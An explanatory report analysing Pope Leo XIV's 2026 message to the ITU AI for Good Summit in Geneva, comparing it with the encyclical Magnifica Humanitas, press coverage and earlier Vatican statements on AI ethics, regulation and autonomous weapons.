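# Pope Leo XIV's Message to the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit

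## What was sent to Geneva, by whom and to whom?

On 8 July 2026 Pope Leo XIV, head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, sent a three-paragraph message to the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly United Nations event in Geneva on the uses of artificial intelligence. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the pope's Secretary of State, signed it, and Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See (the central government of the Catholic Church) at the UN in Geneva, read it aloud. The message greets the participants, offers them the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue", and introduces *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope). Published six weeks earlier, the encyclical is about protecting the human person in the time of AI.

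The fullest account of the day comes from the Caritas in Veritate Foundation (FCIV), a Catholic body that works with the Holy See's mission in Geneva. FCIV reports in *Holy See brings Magnifica Humanitas to the AI for Good Summit* (2026) that the message was read during the opening ceremony. The Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress had reported it by 13:29, and its article *Vatikan wirkt mit beim KI-Gipfel in Genf* adds that the Vatican released the text at the same time. The Holy See's own event at the summit, a panel on the encyclical, began later, at 17:30.

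*Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) is headed as an introduction to a video about the encyclical. The order was slightly odd, because Balestrero read the introduction hours before the audience saw the video at the panel. The heading helps to explain why the message is so brief, since an introduction to a video doesn't need to argue a case.

### What kind of document it was

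The press office titled the text as the pope's message, "signed by" Parolin. The Secretary of State runs the office that handles the pope's correspondence and diplomacy, and he sends many such messages to conferences, bishops and governments. Catholic Culture's *Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI* describes another that Parolin sent "in Pope Leo's name" to the president of Chile's bishops' conference. In these messages, the cardinal writes on the pope's authority and refers to him in the third person. Readers can take the position as Leo's own, though they cannot tell how much of the wording he chose. Some of it is certainly his, because Parolin quotes a speech Leo gave on 25 May, when he presented the encyclical.

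National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026) calls the Geneva text a "letter". The word is fine in everyday English, but it hides the difference between this text and a letter that a pope signs himself, in which he usually writes in the first person and takes personal responsibility for each sentence.

An encyclical has much more authority than either. A pope issues it as teaching, usually for the whole Church and often for "all people of good will" as well, and the Church expects Catholics to accept that teaching even where the pope does not define it as infallible. Later popes and bishops cite it and build on it. A greeting to a conference adds nothing to doctrine. Leo's teaching on AI is in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical he signed on 15 May 2026 and published on 25 May.

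### Whom the Vatican's delegates represented

"The Vatican" can mean either of two distinct legal entities, and both had people in Geneva that week. The pope is sovereign of both. The Holy See is a subject of international law in its own right. It signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors, and did so even in the decades when the popes ruled no territory. Vatican City State is the small territory in Rome that the Lateran Treaty with Italy placed under the pope's sovereignty in 1929. A body called the Governorate administers it.

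The Holy See has been a permanent observer state at the United Nations since 6 April 1964, according to a 2004 General Assembly resolution reproduced by the Holy See's mission in *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The resolution lists treaties to which the Holy See is a party, including the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and the refugee convention. It also made the Holy See's rights as an observer permanent. Its delegates may speak in the general debate, the yearly session attended by heads of state and government, according to UN News' *Resolution expands participation of Holy See in UN*. They may also reply to other speakers, circulate documents and raise points of order, all without asking permission each time, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See role at UN strengthened*. They do not vote in the Assembly, except that the Holy See could nominate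 and vote for judges of the international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* on how the resolution works.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that organises the summit, has 194 Member States. They decide its strategy and budget, and each has one vote at its governing conference. The Vatican is a member, so its delegate can vote at the ITU, though not in the UN General Assembly.

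The ITU member is Vatican City State, not the Holy See. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and the Human Person* (2026), Vatican City State described the Geneva delegation as a joint one from the Holy See and the Governorate, but it put the phrase "an ITU Member since 1932" directly after its own name, which attributes the membership to the state. ITU's *Member States* has an entry for "Vatican" and none for the Holy See, and the historical database LONSEA, in *International Union of Telecommunications*, lists the member as "Vatican State".

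The date is less clear, since the ITU lists the Vatican as joining on 1 June 1929. The most likely explanation is that the ITU did not yet exist under its present name. Surf Wiki dates the merger of its two predecessors, the International Telegraph Union and the International Radiotelegraph Union, to a conference between September and December 1932. The ITU's list includes members from before the merger (Austria is listed as joining in 1866), so the Vatican probably joined the telegraph union in 1929, the year the state was founded, and counts its ITU membership from 1932. Neither Vatican City State nor the ITU says this explicitly.

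The summit takes no votes, but these voting rights explain who attended on 8 July and why. Balestrero spoke as the Holy See's permanent observer. Sister Raffaella Petrini, the President of the Governorate, led the delegation. FCIV lists her and two colleagues from the Governorate, Davide Giordano and Antonino Intersimone, as Vatican City State's delegation to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development whose annual forum ran in Geneva all week. Kathpress reported that Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also attended.

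### The summit that received it

The ITU has held AI for Good every year since 2017. The 2026 edition ran from 7 to 10 July at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, with more than 50 UN bodies as partners and the Swiss Confederation as co-convener. The 7th was a "Day Zero" of demonstrations and workshops, and the summit formally opened on the 8th. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate meeting convened by the General Assembly, took place at the same venue on 6 and 7 July.

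Much of the summit resembles a trade fair. The ITU's press notice (2026) promised 20,000 square metres of exhibition space and more than 200 demonstrations, including humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and brain-computer interfaces. There were also a film festival, a robotics contest for young people and training sessions in AI skills. The featured speakers included the presidents of Rwanda and Estonia, the president of Microsoft, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the singer John Legend. In her keynote on 8 July, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin argued that if people get this right, AI "will not replace human agency. It will amplify it" (quoted in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, 2026). The papal message of the same day mentions the loss of human agency in critical areas.

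ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but that total covers all the week's events, so the summit's own audience was smaller by an unknown amount. *Inside the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (Bustos Iliescu, 2026) gives the comparable figure for 2025 as over 11,000 participants from 169 countries.

Companies and governments pay for much of this. The top-tier sponsors in 2026 were Microsoft, Deloitte, the three big Chinese state-owned telecoms operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Amazon's cloud business, the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, the law firm DLA Piper and ministries from South Korea and Japan were one tier below. Google, TikTok, IBM and Huawei were listed lower down, as partners. The ITU also charged the public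 a participation fee for the first time, but exempted Member States, UN agencies, civil society organisations and anyone under 18. Bustos Iliescu advertised more expensive passes that offered "more direct, high-level interactions".

The summit does not make law. In *From principles to practice* (2026), the ITU described it as a platform for "identifying, showcasing and scaling real-world AI solutions". Its main new political feature in 2026 was the AI for Good Global Commission, which held its first meeting there under Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The commission's more than 40 members include heads of state, senior UN officials and executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and ZTE, but it cannot make rules either, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. The ITU's deputy head,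 Tomas Lamanauskas, told a summit panel that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

Technical standards, which the ITU writes, are a partial exception because companies and regulators often adopt them, though they are voluntary. During the week, the ITU launched one working group on verifying the identity of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and another on "embodied" AI such as robots. Stokel-Walker found Chinese institutions prominent in this work. People hoping to influence binding decisions at AI for Good would probably have a better chance through standards work than at the opening ceremony.

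### What the critics object to

The most serious published criticism is that the companies selling AI have too much say in what counts as "good" at the summit. This criticism became widely known through a dispute in July 2025.

The ITU had invited Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to give a keynote on AI for social good as a new kind of "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* wrote that she had submitted an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to change it substantially or turn it into an informal conversation without slides. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*,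 that she also removed a slide about Meta's alleged use of pirated data. The last dispute was over a slide reading "No AI for War Crimes", which carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to remove the slide or add hundreds of other logos to it, and she refused. They told her to withdraw but relented about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide included.

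In a brief reply, the ITU told Coda Story that speakers were free to give their "personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. Coda Story noted that the agency did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane said nobody from the ITU had contacted her or apologised.

Only Birhane has described the negotiation in detail. But she published both the original and the altered slides, and the ITU did not contradict her when it had a clear chance to, so it seems safe to accept that the organisers asked for the cuts. Their motive is harder to establish. Birhane believes they were protecting the technology industry and the summit's sponsors, and the argument over logos fits that explanation. But the ITU answers to 194 governments and may want to keep a war between parties it deals with off its main stage, whoever its sponsors are. That would explain the edits about Gaza at least as well.

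Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the 2025 summit's Centre Stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, written for the Brookings Institution, Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo (2026) used a similar figure as evidence of "corporate capture", saying that almost half of all speakers came from tech companies. That slightly overstates Birhane's count, which covered only one stage and industry in general. On that stage, industry had more than four times as many speakers as universities and civil society combined.

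In 2026 more than thirty organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the children's rights group 5Rights, raised this complaint about the new Commission. They signed the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which objected to the "apparent absence" of meaningful civil society and academic representation on the Commission. They argued that the ITU has spent two decades as a guardian of the WSIS model, in which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society all take part in governing the internet, and that a commission of politicians and executives breaks with that model. They asked for seats on the Commission and for an explanation of how it relates to the UN's other AI bodies. Their objection was fairly specific to the Commission, since they praised the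 Global Dialogue for including groups like theirs. Free tickets to the summit do not resolve it, because they want a part in setting the Commission's priorities.

The digital rights group Access Now went further and announced a counter-event for 15 July, *Not AI for Good*, directed at the UN's partnerships with technology companies that the group links to human rights abuses and armed conflict. Giulio Coppi, who works on humanitarian issues there, told Stokel-Walker that the summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". This is a fairer description of the sponsor list and the Commission than of the programme, whose advertised speakers included the UN human rights chief Volker Türk, the journalist Maria Ressa, and Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry.

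The Holy See took no visible part in this argument. Vatican City State's report on the opening repeats the ITU's description of the summit almost word for word, along with the ITU's assurance that civil society helps shape the WSIS Forum's agenda.

### The afternoon panel

The Holy See's mission held its session on *Magnifica Humanitas* on the Centre Stage, and Balestrero moderated. Accounts differ on who represented the ITU. Christus Liberat's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), which also gives the starting time, names Bogdan-Martin. FCIV and Vatican City State, in *High-Level Conversation in Geneva on the Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), both name Nur Sulyna Abdullah, the agency's chief of strategic planning and membership. Their reports are so alike that they should probably count as one source. Abdullah is still the better answer, because those reports describe what Abdullah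 did at the start and end of the session, whereas Christus Liberat only lists a name, perhaps from an advance programme.

She showed the video, thanked the pope for his message and introduced the three speakers as representing the kinds of people the Holy See had consulted for the encyclical. The published reports only outline their arguments.

Paolo Carozza teaches law and political science at the University of Notre Dame and co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He argued for ethics in AI development and presented the encyclical as a resource for universities and large technology companies that want to reconcile innovation with human dignity and freedom. Artur Kluz, an investor who founded Kluz Ventures and a prize for technology that serves peace, spoke as an entrepreneur about how Leo's guidance could help people preserve their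 humanity as the technology advances.

Monsignor Paul Tighe, the only Vatican official of the three, is secretary of the Holy See's department for culture and education and a member of its new commission on AI. He said the Church's involvement in this debate follows from its long-standing concern for the human person and the common good, meaning the conditions that let all people and groups flourish. He added that an encyclical's journey continues after publication, as communities receive it, interpret it and put it into practice.

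The panel, a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board and a technology investor, was a friendly one for this audience and included nobody from the groups that had written to the ITU that week. The reports mention no disagreement among the speakers. Abdullah closed by thanking the Holy See for its willingness to engage in public dialogue and said that human dignity and the common good must remain the criteria for judging whether a technology serves humanity.

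## What does the message say, and did it urge the summit to confront misuse?

The message has six sentences and about 240 words. Parolin wishes only for good discussion from the participants, although at least two Catholic news sites reported in a headline that the pope told the UN to "confront AI misuse".

About a quarter of the message is direct quotation, and Parolin borrows several more phrases without marking them. Comparing the quotations and borrowed phrases with their sources shows what he kept and what he left out. The Vatican's official bulletin, *Messaggio del Santo Padre Leone XIV* (2026), identifies English as the message's original language, so readers can draw some conclusions from its exact wording.

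### The greeting

After a sentence of greetings that names the organisers, Parolin writes that AI raises "some of the major questions of our time" about the future of humanity. He says the pope wants to assure participants of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue".

The phrase "major questions of our time" comes from Leo's speech of 25 May, which the Vatican published in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He used it while praising the exchange among that day's speakers, which gave him confidence that people who differ can work out such questions together.

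Parolin took the phrase "epochal turning point" from the same speech and applied it to the present. Leo XIV had used it of the industrial upheaval of 1891, when Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers that began modern Catholic social teaching. The new use is fair, since Leo XIV went on to call AI a transformation "of similar magnitude" with perhaps greater consequences. But his full phrase was "an epochal turning point menacing human dignity", and Parolin left out the last three words, so his version could describe a welcome change as easily as a threat.

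"Openness to dialogue" also appears in paragraph 2 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), where Leo calls it "an integral part of the Church's vocation" because the Church exists as a sign of communion with God and of the unity of the human race. Parolin gives no theological reason. Apart from the prayers in the last sentence, his message has no religious content, which suits a UN audience. He also doesn't name a subject for the dialogue, a Vatican office that would conduct it or a next step.

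### How the encyclical arose

The second paragraph makes up more than half of the message. Parolin begins it with Leo's wish to talk with "all men and women of our time" to find "new paths for the common good" and a dignified life for everyone. Both the wish and its purpose come from paragraph 2 of the encyclical, though Parolin puts only the purpose in quotation marks and gives no reference for either. In the encyclical, "we", meaning the Church, seek these paths together with other people, whereas in the message the pope seeks them.

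Parolin then lists the people whose views shaped the encyclical, copying 42 words of the May speech exactly. Leo had listened to scientists and engineers who work "with sincere enthusiasm" on technologies that could relieve suffering, to political leaders and officials who have "perseveringly sought just rules", and to parents and teachers worried about the young. The passage suited the occasion because many people in the hall could recognise themselves in it.

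Only one sentence in the message deals with harm. In it, Parolin writes that "troubling accounts of the potential misuses of algorithms" and "the loss of human agency in critical areas" also impelled the encyclical. The message's only footnote, attached to this sentence, refers to the May speech. Leo was much more specific at the same point in that speech, where he turned to "other, very troubling voices".

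| Leo's speech, 25 May | Parolin's message, 8 July |
|---|---|
| Increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively" | "the loss of human agency in critical areas" (probably) |
| Algorithms that can block access to healthcare, employment and security, using "data tainted by prejudice and injustice" | "the potential misuses of algorithms" |
| "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made" | No equivalent |
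| The conviction that AI "needs to be disarmed" | No equivalent |

Parolin kept the whole friendly list but cut Leo's 74 words on the troubling reports and the silence of the voiceless to one 28-word sentence, so lack of space doesn't fully explain the difference.

The word "weapons" does not appear in the message. "Loss of human agency" is probably what remains of Leo's remark about weapons that people cannot effectively govern, since nothing else in that part of the speech fits it so well. But the phrase could also cover many other things, such as Leo's worry in paragraph 102 of the encyclical that institutions will hand decisions about jobs, credit and public services entirely to automated systems. A participant who had not read the speech would have had no particular reason to think of war. However, Parolin states this harm more firmly than the first, because he describes only the misuses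 as "potential" and presents the loss of agency as already happening.

The change to the report about algorithms matters more, because it alters the kind of problem Leo described. Misuse suggests that a sound tool is in the wrong hands or is being used for a bad purpose. But if an employer that used to turn away qualified women screens applicants with software trained on its past hiring, the software may reject women while working exactly as the employer intended. Nobody has misused it, and the fault lies in the data and the design.

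Leo XIV makes this argument himself. In paragraph 104 he writes that a system which treats some lives as less worthy is not merely a tool "to be used well", and that people must examine how it was designed as well as what they use it for. In paragraph 112 he adds that the risk "extends beyond the misuse of certain technologies" to a whole outlook in which efficiency becomes the measure of human worth. So the message describes the danger in terms that Leo had found too narrow six weeks earlier. "Potential" is easier to defend, because Leo had spoken of algorithms that "can" block access to services, and he gave no cases or figures. (Whether the harms are real is a separate question, which depends on evidence that neither text offers.)

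Parolin also dropped the people who have no voice when others make decisions, leaving only people whom Leo had been able to hear. The omitted line would have had some relevance at this summit, since civil society groups were complaining that week about their exclusion from the ITU's new commission. There is no sign that Parolin had the dispute in mind.

The message's largest omission is the conclusion of the speech. It keeps the part about listening but leaves out the conviction Leo presented as the result of everything he had heard, that AI must be "disarmed" (roughly, freed from uses that serve domination, exclusion and death). In the speech, he acknowledged that the word was strong and said he had chosen it deliberately, to attract attention and awaken consciences.

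Parolin may have left the argument to the video and the panel, or he may have thought that a call to disarm AI would sound hostile in a greeting to people who build it. Neither he nor the press office has explained the choice. The least likely explanation is that Leo changed his mind. On 30 October he repeated that AI "must be 'disarmed'" and appealed directly to the states about to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

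### The closing wishes

In the last sentence, Parolin wishes the participants "constructive and enriching discussions" and assures them of the pope's prayers in their efforts "to serve humanity". He puts those three words in quotation marks but gives no source.

The words most likely come from the summit's slogan. AI for Good's *AI events calendar* advertised the 2026 meeting as "Unlocking AI's potential to serve humanity", which matches them exactly. Leo uses similar words in paragraph 183 of the encyclical, where he offers the principles of Catholic social doctrine as criteria for judging whether technologies "truly serve humanity or are subjugating it". But Leo uses them as part of a test, whereas Parolin, like the slogan, applies them to the participants' own efforts.

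If the slogan is the source, Parolin was being courteous when he repeated the hosts' stated aim and promised prayers for it. The quotation marks leave open whether the summit achieves that aim, though reading them as irony would be a stretch. Leo ended the May speech with a blessing, but this text, for a mostly secular audience, has none.

### Did the pope tell the UN to confront misuse?

Ishmael Adibuah's story about the message for EWTN News ran in both the National Catholic Register and Catholic World Report under the headline "Pope Leo XIV Tells UN: Confront AI Misuse to Promote Human Dignity", so the two appearances count as one reading of the message.

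That reading is wrong. Parolin offers greetings, assurances, explanations and wishes, but he never tells the participants to confront anything, and he uses no imperative and no "must" or "should". The word "misuses" appears once, in an explanation of why Leo wrote a document he had already published. The phrase "human dignity" does not appear. The closest phrase is the "dignified life for all" that Leo hopes dialogue will promote, which comes two sentences before "misuses". Parolin asks for no law, treaty, standard or ban. "Tells UN" is also imprecise, because the audience at this UN event included many people from companies and universities.

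The papal greeting to the same summit in July 2025, signed by Parolin, did include a request. According to the Catholic news site Light of Truth, it encouraged participants to establish "coordinated local and global governance of AI", founded on the "inherent dignity" of the person. The EWTN headline would describe that message more fairly than the 2026 one.

Adibuah's own story does not support the headline either. It opens with Leo calling for dialogue while "acknowledging the serious concerns that remain", which is close to what Parolin wrote, and it accurately quotes the sentence about misuses, including the word "potential". Editors usually write headlines, so an editor may have introduced the mistake. The story's final paragraph also mentions a separate statement in which the Holy See's Geneva mission wrote of the need for more human oversight of autonomous systems, and a hurried editor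 could easily have confused it with the message.

There is a reasonable case for the headline, and it rests on the encyclical. Parolin wrote his text to introduce *Magnifica Humanitas* to this audience, and Leo XIV addressed that document to "all men and women of goodwill", which takes in anyone at the summit. Its demands are plain enough:

- Governments need "adequate regulatory tools" to restrain technological power (paragraph 5), and an appeal to ethics in the abstract is no substitute for robust laws and independent oversight (106).
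- Where algorithms influence credit, hiring or access to services, people must be able to understand and contest the decisions (164).
- Nobody may entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems (198), and states need a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race (200).

Nearly all of this is based on human dignity. On this view, recommending the encyclical to people who develop and regulate AI also means recommending its demands. One could also argue that a speaker who mentions "troubling accounts" to the people best placed to act on them normally hopes they will.

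This is a good argument about what Leo wants, but a weaker defence of the headline. Readers would take "tells UN" to mean that the pope said this to the summit that day, and he said nothing of the kind. An editor who wanted to stress the demands could have written that the Vatican had presented the UN summit with an encyclical calling for AI regulation, which would have been accurate and no less newsworthy. "Confront AI misuse" is also a poor summary of the encyclical, because Leo firmly argues that misuse is only part of the danger.

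### How other outlets reported it

Most other outlets led with dialogue, and some made the opposite error. Catholic Culture's headline, *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes*, is accurate, but the article lists the scientists, officials, parents and teachers and omits the sentence on misuses and lost agency. Its readers would have thought the message entirely friendly. Vatican City State did much the same on its website, giving the theme as the Holy See's presence and openness to dialogue and linking to the full text.

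The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* printed almost all of the message, so readers could check the headline against the text. "Urges" is a little strong for a message in which the pope offers dialogue and wishes the participants well in their own, but it is far less misleading than "confront".

Aleteia's headline, *Vatican presents AI encyclical at Geneva summit*, describes the occasion better than the others. But the line beneath it, which describes Leo as "urging a dialogue to address the loss of human agency", joins two ideas that Parolin kept separate. In the message, the purpose of the dialogue is the common good, and the loss of agency is one of the reasons Leo wrote the encyclical.

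The Holy See's news service overstated the harms. Vatican News' *Pope on AI* (2026) quotes the "potential misuses" correctly in its first sentence, but later gives "the negative impacts that AI has had on humans and society" as another reason for the encyclical, which presents a possibility as an established fact. Leo may well believe this, but Parolin was more cautious. Other Catholic sites republished the report, including the sentence about negative impacts.

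John Hanretty of the American Catholic network Relevant Radio added the most to the text. In *Pope Leo Encourages Dialogue on AI for the Common Good*, he drops "potential" and describes the loss of human decision-making as "increasing". He ends by saying that Leo encouraged everyone involved to use AI in ways that "uphold the dignity of every person", but Parolin did not make that appeal. Hanretty and the EWTN headline writer both added human dignity where it was absent from the text, perhaps because people expect a pope to talk about it.

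Like Parolin, the Spanish site InfoVaticana described the misuse of algorithms as a possibility and the loss of human decision-making as already under way. But its article *El Vaticano presenta la encíclica Magnifica Humanitas en la cumbre* (2026) overstated the message's purpose by reporting that it presents the encyclical as the Holy See's main contribution to the international debate on AI, a ranking Parolin did not make.

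Kathpress followed the text most closely. It called the message a *Grußbotschaft* (greeting) and reported the offer of dialogue, the possible misuse of algorithms, the loss of agency and the prayers, without adding a demand. Its only real mistake was shortening the list of people Leo had listened to, so that he appears to have heard only from scientists and engineers.

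## How does it differ from what the Vatican had said before?

Parolin had also written to the previous year's summit, held from 8 to 11 July 2025, and that time he made a request of the participants. Balestrero read the message on AI Governance Day, which Vatican City State (2025) called the most important day of the summit. Leo XIV's *Message of the Holy Father* (2025) has about 500 words, roughly twice as many as the 2026 text, and Parolin used the extra length to make an argument.

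### The message of July 2025

After congratulating the ITU on its 160th anniversary, Parolin wrote that about 2.6 billion people still lack access to communication technologies, especially in rural and low-income areas.

Parolin wrote that AI systems can adapt to many situations on their own by making "purely technical algorithmic choices". They can also simulate parts of human reasoning and do particular tasks very fast, but they cannot replicate moral discernment or form genuine relationships. He argued that people therefore have to supply the moral judgement, and that their sense of responsibility has to grow along with the technology. That responsibility begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and users share it. He concluded that AI needs regulatory frameworks "centered on the human person" and based on more than usefulness and efficiency.

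Parolin then encouraged the participants, on Leo's behalf, to "establish a coordinated local and global governance of AI" based on human dignity and fundamental freedoms. The request was fairly vague, as he named no treaty, institution or deadline. The summit also had no power to establish governance of any kind. But participants who wanted papal support for regulating AI could still quote the request.

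The argument is weak where it moves from shared responsibility to regulation. If developers, managers and users are all responsible, each can blame the others when something goes wrong, and Parolin didn't explain how rules would resolve this. His main source, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), explains more. Much of his wording comes, without acknowledgement, from this note by the Vatican departments (dicasteries) for doctrine and for culture and education. *Antiqua et Nova* says that ultimate responsibility for a decision made with AI should rest with the human decision-makers, with accountability at each stage, and that regulation should keep every legal entity answerable for its use of AI.

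Parolin also made one of the borrowed sentences firmer. The dicasteries had written that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment. He dropped "currently", which turned a remark about present systems into a claim about AI in general. The firmer version fits the rest of the note, where the dicasteries deny that AI can think or be a moral agent.

### The two messages compared

| Subject | July 2025 | July 2026 |
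|---|---|---|
| Request to participants | Seek "ethical clarity" and establish local and global governance | None |
| Regulation | AI needs regulatory frameworks centred on the person | A mention of officials who have sought "just rules" |
| Responsibility | Begins with developers, managers and overseers; users share it | Nothing |
| Limits of machines | No moral discernment or genuine relationships | Nothing |
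| Access to technology | 2.6 billion people lack it | Nothing |
| Human dignity | The basis for governance | A "dignified life for all" |
| Harms from AI | None named | Potential misuses of algorithms; loss of human agency |
| The Holy See's own part | Nothing beyond greetings and prayers | "Presence and openness to dialogue" |

In 2025 Parolin called for rules without naming any harm that AI might do, while in 2026 he named two harms but did not call for rules or any other response. He did not mention weapons in either year, though in 2025 he listed the military among the areas that AI is transforming.

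The Vatican has not explained the change, but the most convincing inference is that Leo had been pope for only two months in July 2025 and had not yet written anything substantial on AI. If Parolin wanted the summit to hear an argument, he had to include it in the greeting, and he took it from a document issued under Pope Francis. A year later, he could refer the audience to an encyclical.

The difference probably also reflects the occasion. The earlier message called for governance on a day devoted to that subject, while the 2026 message was part of an opening ceremony. The Holy See's diplomats were also asking for specific rules elsewhere in Geneva that week, so the message did not need to request them.

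A softer policy would also explain the missing request, but Leo renewed his call to "disarm" AI in October, which makes that less likely. If Parolin sends a message to the 2027 summit and again asks for nothing, even without a new encyclical to present, a change of policy will look more likely.

### The Rome Call

Pope Paul VI spoke about computers as early as 1964, in an address to the staff of a centre for automated linguistic analysis. The Vatican's best-known early initiative on AI is the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics. The academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed it on 28 February 2020 with Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly III of IBM, Italy's minister of innovation and the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam signed it at a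 ceremony in the Vatican in January 2023 (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023).

The signatories accepted six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Most are so general that a company could sign them without changing anything. The explanation of reliability, for instance, is that "AI must be reliable". But two proposals are more specific. The signatories proposed considering a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an automated decision and the purpose of the system that made it. They also wanted new forms of regulation for technologies with a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

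Signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics commit to "follow and comply with" its principles, according to *The call*, the document's web page. The text provides for no inspections, reports or penalties. *Pope to endorse principles on AI ethics with Microsoft, IBM*, a news agency story in Manila Bulletin, noted at the time that it was unclear how the companies would put the principles into practice. The closest thing to an answer was that IBM wanted a doctor to remain involved whenever its AI made healthcare recommendations. The same week, IBM announced a partnership with the Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome to speed up the diagnosis and treatment of brain tumours.

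The Call gave the Vatican an early place in a discussion that companies dominated, and it brought in other religions. But it was a weak constraint on those companies, because they had helped to launch it and nobody checked whether they complied.

### Francis turns to governments

Pope Francis supported the Rome Call, but by December 2023 he was asking for much more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), the annual papal message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he wrote that it is not enough to presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically. He said institutions must examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected. He addressed the message to heads of state and government, among others, and urged the world's nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI "in its many forms".

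Francis's call for a treaty is the most ambitious legal request in the Vatican's statements on AI before the encyclical. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in debates about regulation. He left everything else open, including who would enforce the treaty and what a government would have to stop doing. A single treaty covering mortgage decisions, election interference and weapons, all of which he discussed, would be very hard to draft. His request is easier to read as a statement of direction than as a negotiating proposal.

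On weapons, Francis asked at this stage only for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". He went further six months later, on 14 June 2024, when he spoke in southern Italy to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. He asked them to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", since no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The full text is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). The Catholic magazine America (2024) reported that he read only part of the speech aloud because of time limits, though all of it entered the official record.

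Francis based the demand on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose among options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inferences, but deciding also takes practical wisdom, which he thought only people have. He illustrated the danger with software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts reoffending from categories that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago can therefore influence the result, but the software can't account for the possibility that the prisoner has changed. If the judge simply follows the prediction, the software has in effect made the decision.

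Some of the technical description in the speech is now outdated, especially the statement that generative AI does not develop new analyses or concepts. But the case for having humans make decisions doesn't depend on that statement, because a system could produce original ideas and still be unable to take responsibility for a prison sentence.

Francis did not repeat the request for a general AI treaty when he addressed the G7, although few groups were better placed to start one. He told the leaders that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for good use of AI, and left them to choose the legal instruments.

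### *Antiqua et Nova*

The two dicasteries published their note on 28 January 2025, with Francis's approval. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, explains in *Antiqua et nova* (Filipović) that the note brings together and summarises what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. That made it a convenient source for Parolin that summer. The American Catholic magazine Commonweal observed that news coverage focused on the note's calls for oversight and regulation, while much of the text is a reflection on what human beings are.

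That reflection begins with the word "intelligence". The dicasteries argue that in AI research the word refers to performance. The Turing test, for example, counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. They argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whose body, relationships, moral formation and search for truth all shape it. A machine and a person can therefore produce outputs that look the same but come from different kinds of ability. *AI* (Tornielli, 2025), a commentary in the Vatican newspaper, says more bluntly that AI performs tasks but does not think, and that its name misleads people.

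A reader who does not share the note's Christian view of body and soul may find this argument unconvincing, because it partly defines intelligence in a way that excludes machines. The practical conclusions are easier to accept on other grounds. The requirement that a person remain responsible does not depend on the theology, because courts can hold people and companies to account, and nobody yet knows what it would mean to punish software.

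The note is also more critical of the industry than the Rome Call was. The dicasteries warn that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI and could use them for corporate gain or to steer public opinion. They make every level of society responsible for managing AI wisely, under the principle of subsidiarity (decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well). This principle probably helps explain why Parolin asked for "local and global" governance six months later.

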